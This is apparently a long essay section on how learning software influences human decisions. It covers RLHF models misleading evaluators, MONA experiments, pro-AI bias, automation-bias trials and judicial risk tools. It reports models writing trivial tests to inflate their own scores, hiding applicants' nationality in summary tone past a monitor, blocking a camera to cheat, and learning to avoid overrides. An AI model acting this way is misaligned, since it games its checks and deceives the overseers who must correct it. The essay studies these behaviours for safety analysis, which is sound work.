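An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used real people to judge models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers build an automatic scorer that imitates human judgements, then train a model to score well on it. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for judging correctly.

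After training, the share of programs that the ten student judges approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students accepted 47.9 percent of incorrect programs, up from 29.6 percent. Because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, the automatic scorer used each problem's two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including new ones the students wrote, but not more thorough ones. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read.

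The 35 people who judged the answers were misled too. When the model was trained with a scorer based on general user preferences, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this part of the experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered, and the automatic scorer was never given the passages at all. As a result, the model could rarely find the right answer, and the scorer could reward arguments only for sounding good.

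When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The question-answering figures are therefore weak evidence about well-run training, and the programming figures need to be replicated. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users, and the critics accept that training on users' ratings has led models to mislead people in practice.

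The faulty scorer resembles an official who approves recommendations without opening the case file. If a vendor trains software on that official's approvals, the training rewards explanations that sound right to someone who cannot check them. Giving reviewers the file and enough time to read it would therefore improve both the training data and the individual decisions.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions that earned reward only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These versions became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. The explanations for their answers were often unconvincing, and evaluators frequently marked themselves unsure. This training did not reward persuasion, and the model could not change the correct answers or tests used to grade it.

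### An advisor that learns what its client will believe

Software can also learn to advise a client whose best decision differs from the advisor's. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) simulated this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each action works in each situation. The advisor's actions were messages about a number that only it could see. The simulated client used the advisor's current habits to calculate what number each message implied on average, then made the decision that was best for the client.

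When the advisor and client wanted the same decisions, the advisor learned to communicate well even if its first messages were meaningless. In 1,000 runs with 21 possible numbers, the client always got at least 98 percent of the benefit of full information, but never 100 percent. The advisor occasionally sent random messages to explore, so the client treated every message with some caution and moved its decisions toward the average. In response, the advisor learned to exaggerate, much as Xu and Dean's algorithm would for a cautious loan manager, and it ended up sending the same messages for different extreme numbers.

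Calvano and colleagues then made the advisor prefer decisions higher by a tenth or a fifth of the scale. The care firm in the previous section had the smaller gap, preferring awards a tenth of the scale above each client's need. The messages never settled into fixed meanings. In the care example, the firm's software would learn to report slightly more need than a client had, the agency would discount the report, and the software would exaggerate more. Eventually the software would rarely use its lowest message. The agency would then treat that message as uninformative and respond with an average award, so the software would start using it for clients with middling needs, and the cycle would continue.

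A client who kept up with these shifting messages could still learn from them. Only the highest cases shared a message, and both sides did better than in the best stable arrangement that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. For the care agency, that arrangement was the pair of coarse reports, which left it worse off than obeying the biased firm. An advisor that keeps learning might therefore make discretion more attractive than the earlier comparison suggested. Calvano and colleagues compare the learned messages with the stable arrangement, not with a client who always complies, so their results don't show whether discretion would beat obedience.

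The result also depends on the client being very attentive. A caseworker who learned last year what the software's "moderate" usually meant could misread it this year. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative when the client adapts more slowly than the advisor, and they propose testing their findings on people.

### Whether a learner responds to being overruled

When staff override software that is still learning, the effect depends on the training method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses learners whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced by a supervisor.

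Some methods try out whole strategies and keep the ones with the highest total reward, which favours strategies that avoid any override that lowers the reward. A system trained this way could learn to word a recommendation so that it passes a check, or to steer events toward situations where nobody checks. Sarsa, a method that estimates future reward from the actions actually carried out, can also favour situations with fewer overrides. Q-learning instead estimates future reward as if the best available action will always follow. Langlois and Everitt proved that it eventually learns the same behaviour as it would if nobody ever overruled it.

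The paper does not discuss binding commitments, but its result bears on them. If an agency's software learns in this way, a promise to carry out every recommendation shouldn't change what the software eventually learns to recommend, because it already learns as though every recommendation will take effect. But a system selected on its total results could change its advice considerably, because trying to avoid overrides would no longer improve those results.

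But the training records must show what staff actually did. Suppose software recommends closing a case, a supervisor investigates instead, and the family does well. If the record attributes that outcome to the investigation, the software learns about the effects of investigating. If the record attributes it to the recommendation to close, the software learns to predict and influence the supervisor's reaction. Calvano and colleagues' advisor also used Q-learning, but it learned to adapt to the client because it estimated the value of its messages, not of the client's decisions.

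Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner that ignores overrides also fails to avoid damage to its own ability to act, such as when a robot wears out a motor.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Another way to discourage influence is to stop rewarding a system for what happens later. Krueger and colleagues showed in experiments how an outer loop can undo this, and they tried to fix the problem by rotating learners among copies of the environment. If a learner gave up reward to improve its environment, the next learner there would get the benefit. Rotation greatly reduced this unwanted behaviour in their simplest tests, though it still occurred up to 20 percent of the time with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

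Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), which combines a short horizon with the judgement of an overseer who looks further ahead. After each step, the system receives a reward for that step alone, which can include the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Later events do not change that reward, so the system learns long-term plans only if the overseer approves of them in advance.

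The first MONA experiment let a model influence how its own work would be graded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In an invented example, thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 0.6 points on thorough tests or 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step with the total, 1.6 or 2, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards that step with only its own 1 point in either case, so trivial tests have no advantage.

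In the experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests and poor code. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. An agency that looked only at measured reward would have picked the model that wrote worse programs.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text without mentioning it. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully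 for an English one. A monitor almost never objected. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing it.

The third experiment was a small grid game in which the system earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the system could block its view and push in a second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites published results in which a neural network cheated in 91.5 percent of games after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and completed the task properly in 99.9 percent of games. That version of MONA used a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with overseers that had to learn what to approve. In the best of these short trials, the system never cheated but completed the task in only 11.9 percent of games, probably because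 it had trained too little. The trials were too small to show how safe a learned overseer would be after full training.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results, even with a one-step horizon. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with a separate decision model that did not change during training, and rewarded each summary according to the decision that followed from it. The model writing the summaries again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the decision model's choices changed accordingly. This is the closest of these experiments to a binding commitment, because the decision model always relied on the summary and had no other information about the applicant.

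A system trained with MONA can also increase its reward by misleading the overseer about a single step. If caseworkers' acceptance serves as the approval, a persuasive recommendation still gets more reward than a plain one. Without an outer loop, though, the system gains nothing from building trust for later recommendations, because its discount factor of 0 is below Oberman's threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. An agency that must explain its decisions to the people affected might be more willing to accept that loss than a company looking for new trading strategies. In 2025 the researchers thought existing systems probably didn't need the method, and they intended it for more capable ones.

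### Persuading staff or controlling the outcome

Training rewards different kinds of influence when people are free to reject an AI system's advice than when they have committed to follow it. Suppose an employment service uses software to recommend training courses. Of the clients who take the recommended course, 60 percent find work, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. Staff accept 60 percent of recommendations. A vendor considers two changes to the software. More persuasive wording would raise acceptance to 80 percent. Favouring course providers that count very short jobs as employment would add 5 percentage points to the recorded success rate among clients who take the recommended course, without helping anyone. Staff would not notice this second change. The table shows how many percentage points each change would add to the software's training score.

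| Training score | Persuasive wording, staff may refuse | Persuasive wording, advice is binding | Generous counting, staff may refuse | Generous counting, advice is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded success rate | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

One drawback of letting people decide whether to follow advice is that training on acceptance strongly rewards persuasion. Persuasion isn't always harmful, and in this example the better wording helps two more clients in every hundred find work. But the acceptance score would rise by the same 20 points if the recommended courses were useless.

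A binding commitment removes the reward for persuasion and increases the reward for counting results generously. It also makes acceptance useless as a training score, because every recommendation is accepted. A vendor that had trained on acceptance would need another measure, and recorded outcomes are an obvious choice. The commitment could therefore lead the vendor to train on recorded outcomes just when the software has the most control over them.

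The experiments support both halves of this comparison, but not equally well. Williams and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on approval produces persuasion, although their users were simulated. For control of outcomes, the best evidence comes from the model that wrote easy tests for itself and the one that steered loan decisions through its summaries. An important exception is Wen and colleagues' models trained on correctness, which misled people less because the correct answers were fixed in advance. Rewarding outcomes is much safer when the advisor cannot change how they are measured.

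None of these researchers trained the same system twice, once with people who could refuse its advice and once with people who had to follow it. Calvano and colleagues came closest, with a variation in which some clients took every message at face value. The main patterns remained, and the advisor came to use the messages with their ordinary meanings, but they ran the variation to check whether their findings were robust, not to measure how advice changes as more clients comply. A direct test could adapt Williams and colleagues' simulation by making a growing share of users do whatever the model recommends. If the comparison above is right, persuasion would decline as that share grew, and the model would more often try to control the later ratings by other means.

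### Whether systems try to extend their authority

The experiments also don't show a system acting to renew or widen its own mandate. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found ways to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Escaping a check gives a system more control in practice, but differs from persuading an institution to remove the check.

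A system could also gain authority if it tended to recommend AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest or what kind of company to start. An AI-related option appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. That could be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The researchers therefore also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10 percent, while the actual difference between matched jobs was under 3 percent.

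*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) shows more directly than the salary study that a similar preference affects whom models would trust with a decision. Models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms. But when they saw how a person and an algorithm had performed, they more often chose the algorithm to make the next prediction, even though the two had done equally well overall. The models included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now old.

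Neither study shows that training rewarded these preferences. Both tested finished models, which could have picked up a preference for AI from the text they were trained on. The preference would still matter to a manager who asked a language model whether to make an algorithm's recommendations binding, because the model might favour the algorithm over equally good caseworkers.

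## Experiments on how readily people follow AI advice when no rule requires it

A promise to follow all advice changes little if people already follow nearly all of it. In experiments where people could refuse advice, they followed most of it, and many of their refusals were mistakes.

### Telling justified reliance from automation bias

Someone who accepts nine recommendations in ten from software that is right nine times in ten may be using it well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two ways of using such software badly. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it, as when a caseworker investigates a safe family because of a high score. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a caseworker sees a low score and skips the notes that describe the danger. Most of the experiments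 below measure only errors of commission, because the software in them always gives an answer.

Researchers can separate justified reliance from automation bias by recording what people decide alone, showing them the advice, and comparing how they react when it is right with how they react when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw an AI assistant's recommendation and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could change the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

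In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and the physician switched to the right answer 64.3 percent of the time. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer 64.6 percent of the time. Perfect judgement would make both figures 100 percent, while always following the assistant would make them 100 and 0. The physicians clearly used some judgement, but they still adopted the assistant's answer in 127 of these 219 disagreements, or 58 percent, although no rule required them to.

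When physicians disagreed with the assistant, they adopted its answer in 75 percent of cases where they thought at least one source supported it and 25 percent of the others. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw none. The citations were a reasonable guide to accuracy, since the assistant was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support and 66 percent of the rest. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more favorably.

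### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

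Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those three was about twice as large.

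The trial is good evidence that bad advice can do harm even when trained physicians are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap was due to automation bias, because no group worked without AI. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation would still tend to do worse than one helped by a correct recommendation. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure unaided accuracy, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that level.

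*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings and said they came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues cite reviews from 2012 and 2017 that found the same problem with earlier medical software. In one, clinicians gave up a right judgement for wrong advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases, and in the other, faulty advice raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26 percent.

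### Why harmful adoption can look rare

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a type of DNA test. The AI improved average performance. But in about 7 percent of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

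An expert could make this mistake without fully adopting the AI's figure. On average, experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate, so an expert who first said 20 percent and then saw 40 would settle near 30 and cross the line. Experts gave the AI more weight when they had a time limit, which made their errors larger but not more frequent. Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, because experts' estimates vary. The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody judged the images a second time without the AI.

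The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with a trial in which eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without an AI's prediction, at least four weeks apart. With the prediction, their accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent, and they did better in all four tasks. A pathologist who had been right without the AI adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2 percent.

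Yet the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. In 93 of these, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The pathologist had therefore been right alone in at most 39 of these 120 readings, and adopted the AI's mistake in 12 of them, or at least 31 percent. The comparable figure for Chanda and colleagues' physicians is 35 percent (17 of 48). The pathologists received far less bad advice, but they may have been no better than the physicians at resisting it.

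A low rate of harm in a trial is therefore reassuring only while the software's error rate stays low. Guo and colleagues also tested their AI on new patients, using some tasks that were not in the pathologists' trial. In one, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AI wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none. If pathologists would have been right about all 95 on their own but deferred to the AI in a third of them, about 30 of the 300 patients would receive a wrong result.

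### When overrides improve decisions

People can also lose accuracy by refusing good advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so more than two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed the advice.

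The participants were more likely to reject wrong advice (39 percent of the time) than right advice (28 percent). But right advice was three times as common, so their overrides could improve accuracy only if they were more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, and they were only 1.4 times as likely.

When there are two options and the advice is right with probability *a*, overrides help only if the override rate for wrong advice is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate for right advice. This threshold is 1 for advice that is right half the time, 9 for advice that is right 90 percent of the time, and 49 at 98 percent. As software becomes more accurate, staff have to be much more selective for their overrides to help.

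Overrides did help in an experiment where most of the advice was wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven that counted were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have been correct 43 percent of the time, while participants judged about 67 percent of the suggestions correctly.

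The published counts from the two medical experiments allow the same comparison.

| Experiment | Accuracy of always following the advice | People's accuracy with the advice | People's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 43% | 67% | Not measured |
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 64% | Not measured |
| Skin disease (Chanda and colleagues) | 88% | 83% | 71% |
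| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 98% | 92% | 83% |

In the last three experiments, people would have done better by following every recommendation. The lung pathologists rejected correct predictions roughly 350 times and wrong ones 27 times. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians using AI did better than physicians with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone.

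I think this is the best experimental argument for binding commitments, but people in the experiments in the table judged from much the same material as the AI. A caseworker who has met the family often knows something the software doesn't, and by Xu's test, described earlier, leaving the decision to a person is most valuable in such cases. The comparison also requires an agency to know how accurate the advice is in its own cases. Participants in the emissions experiment would have lost 24 percentage points by accepting all the advice.

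### Effort, attitudes and presentation

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people reject less advice when rejecting it takes more work. Half of their participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the others also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type a figure rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI's errors. This is correct, but the extra work did not reduce overall accuracy. The group that had to supply corrections was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

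The Home Office's requirement that staff explain rejections of IPIC's recommendations might similarly reduce overrides without making decisions worse on average, though writing an explanation to a manager is a heavier burden than copying a number from a table.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more consistently. People who viewed it favourably missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. That last result fits poorly with other research, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, though three suggestions may have been too few to have that effect.

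The participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that broke the task's rules about what to count. If a system learned from these rejections, the training would strongly discourage swapped digits but discourage misapplied rules much less. Wen and colleagues found a similar weakness in their programming model.

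The way advice is presented can affect whether people accept it almost as much as whether the advice is right. In the simplest version of the used-car experiment, participants saw only the AI's overall verdict and accepted 68 percent of right advice and 56 percent of wrong advice, a difference of 12 points. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, each with a short explanation. They accepted 77 percent of right advice and 65 percent of wrong advice. The fuller display raised acceptance by about 9 points whether or not the advice was right.

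Mishra and colleagues traced part of this effect to cases where the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed. In those cases, participants were more willing to follow the overall verdict, even though the researchers had made it equally accurate when the two disagreed. The explanations raised the share of correct decisions, but mostly because they led people to accept more advice, and most of the advice was right.

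### When habit works almost like a mandate

These results suggest that software can have much of the influence a binding commitment would give it, even when an agency makes no such commitment. In the earlier employment service example, where forecasts had a weight of 0.8 under full compliance, an extreme forecast scored best once staff followed more than 62.5 percent of forecasts. The used-car participants agreed with 69.5 percent of the advice without being required to. That figure overstates their reliance on the advice, because some would have reached the same verdict alone.

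An agency whose staff follow nine recommendations in ten has already given its software most of the control over outcomes that a mandate would. A system trained on recorded results has nearly the same incentive to shape those results as it would under a mandate, and staff overrides restrain it only if staff mainly reject bad advice. In the used-car experiment, changing a recommendation from right to wrong raised its chance of rejection only from 28 to 39 percent. A system trained to get its advice accepted would therefore lose little by giving bad advice, and could make up much of that loss with a better display.

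An average compliance rate can also hide large differences between cases. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* cites work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who call it selective adherence when people follow an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others. Suppose caseworkers act on 95 percent of high risk scores for families they already distrust, but only 75 percent of high scores for other families. If the two groups are the same size, the agency reports 85 percent compliance even though families with the same score get different treatment.

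If the vendor trains the software on acceptance, the software will do better on that measure by giving more of its high scores to the distrusted families. A binding commitment would have the advantage of removing this incentive from then on, because it would treat equal scores equally. But it would also carry out any bias the software had already learned from past acceptances, and no caseworker could object.

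### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in many experiments have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, while experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed a weaker bias or none. The used-car and emissions experiments may therefore exaggerate how poorly professionals would judge advice. But the dermatology physicians and pathologists, working in their own fields, still gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the AI contradicted it.

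Most randomized trials of AI diagnosis have used written cases instead of live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In a live consultation, a physician can resolve a doubt by asking the patient another question, but may have less time to think it over.

Participants in these experiments had no backlog of cases and no manager who would later ask why they had overruled the software. A heavy workload would probably reduce overrides, because finding a reason to reject advice takes time. The threat of blame could increase or reduce compliance. An official who overrides a low score and is wrong has nobody else to blame, which favours compliance, but a physician who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may check it more carefully. Bengio and colleagues report that the strength of automation bias appears to vary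 with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The field studies in the next section cover judges and call screeners who work under some of these pressures.

The experiments are also short, so they cannot show reliance building up over years as it does in Oberman's model. One longer study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped 6 percent three months after they began using it. If staff lose skills this way, their later overrides may be less accurate than those of people who are new to the software.

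Experiments usually plant errors far more often than they would occur in software that an agency would consider following automatically. The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice saw an error in half of their cases. The lung pathologists, by contrast, saw one wrong prediction in about 44 readings. An official using equally accurate software would get little practice at noticing its mistakes.

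## Field studies of courts and child protection agencies that could overrule a score

Judges have often followed a recommended default far less than participants in the experiments above followed AI advice. In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate. Judges could still demand bail, which is money a defendant deposits to stay free until trial. In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

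The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reported that the median judge granted release without money bail, the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, to only 37 percent of them, and so overruled the default about two times in three. If every judge had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 points, but it rose by 4, from 63 to 67 percent. Release without bail increased more than this at first, but the increase faded, and some of the people whom judges excused from bail would probably have managed to pay it.

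The default did have some influence of its own. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed what judges did even where the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to the tool's advice if someone freed on that advice is later arrested.

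### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia gave its sentencing tool even less force. From July 2002, it was used statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent record and whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff set to identify the least risky quarter, a ticked box on the judge's form recommended an alternative such as probation. Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. But the guidelines allowed both the usual sentence and the alternative, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

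Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the state's felony sentences from the two years before and after the tool was introduced, and compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not. Judges followed the recommendation in 44 percent of the cases that had one. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have kept some of these people out of jail or prison anyway. They isolated the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those who narrowly missed a recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

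The state wanted the tool to reduce the number of people sent to prison, but it did not. Judges were more lenient with people who had the tick and harsher with people who lacked it, and these effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that reoffending fell, though it should have, because prison places had moved from low scorers to high scorers. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years.

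A separate tool for sex offences had an unplanned effect. Its only formal role was to authorise longer sentences for people with high scores, but after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as several judges suggested to them. This is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky, and it means an agency can't predict the effect of advice from the wording of the rule alone.

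Age explains much of the disagreement between Virginia's judges and the tool for nonviolent offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous spells of adult incarceration added only nine. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 from jail or prison than an older one with the same score. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with 15 in a simulation where judges always obeyed it.

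Whether these overrides were mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only aim is to prevent crime by locking up the people most likely to commit it, leniency toward the young is a mistake that a binding commitment would correct. But if young people are also less to blame for what they do, the judges were considering something the score left out. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac state that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

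Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants not recommended for an alternative, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant one to black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial gaps across the state, but in the courts that responded most to the tool, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. If judges had always followed the tool, the gap might also have widened, but that result disappeared when the simulation replaced the lightest sentences with short jail terms. To test whether judges departed from the tool because they had spotted risks not captured by its score, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from more facts. It did not predict which recommendations judges would reject.

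Judges used the tool less over time, as they had in Kentucky. They diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 percent in the later ones. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. Among released offenders, the tenth it rated riskiest reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the tenth it rated safest, but neither the tool nor the researchers' own score explained more than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended.

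Probation officers and prosecutors filled in the scoring worksheets, so they could have nudged a defendant across the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac looked for clusters of scores near the cutoff, and for sudden changes there in defendants' age, race or criminal record, and found no evidence of manipulation. But judges could ignore the score without penalty, so these officials had little to gain from manipulating it. They would be more tempted to do so if the score bound the judge.

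### The few bail judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. These judges had a single lawful aim, to release most defendants while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests. That makes it easier to tell whether an override was right than in Virginia, where judges could weigh blame and mercy. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases and release in the rest, and judges could depart from it for any reason. They overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

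Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will see fewer of them arrested. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. The researchers ask what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If only 12 of those would have failed in either way, the judge's choices caused two extra failures.

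This judge detained some of the 80, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so more lenient judges had released similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for low-scoring defendants against the misconduct that followed, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct if a judge had released them all.

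By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so the results don't seem to reflect judges caring more about one of these outcomes than the others.

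The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the information on the tool's list much as their colleagues did, but used other information differently. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money than the weaker judges, who gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

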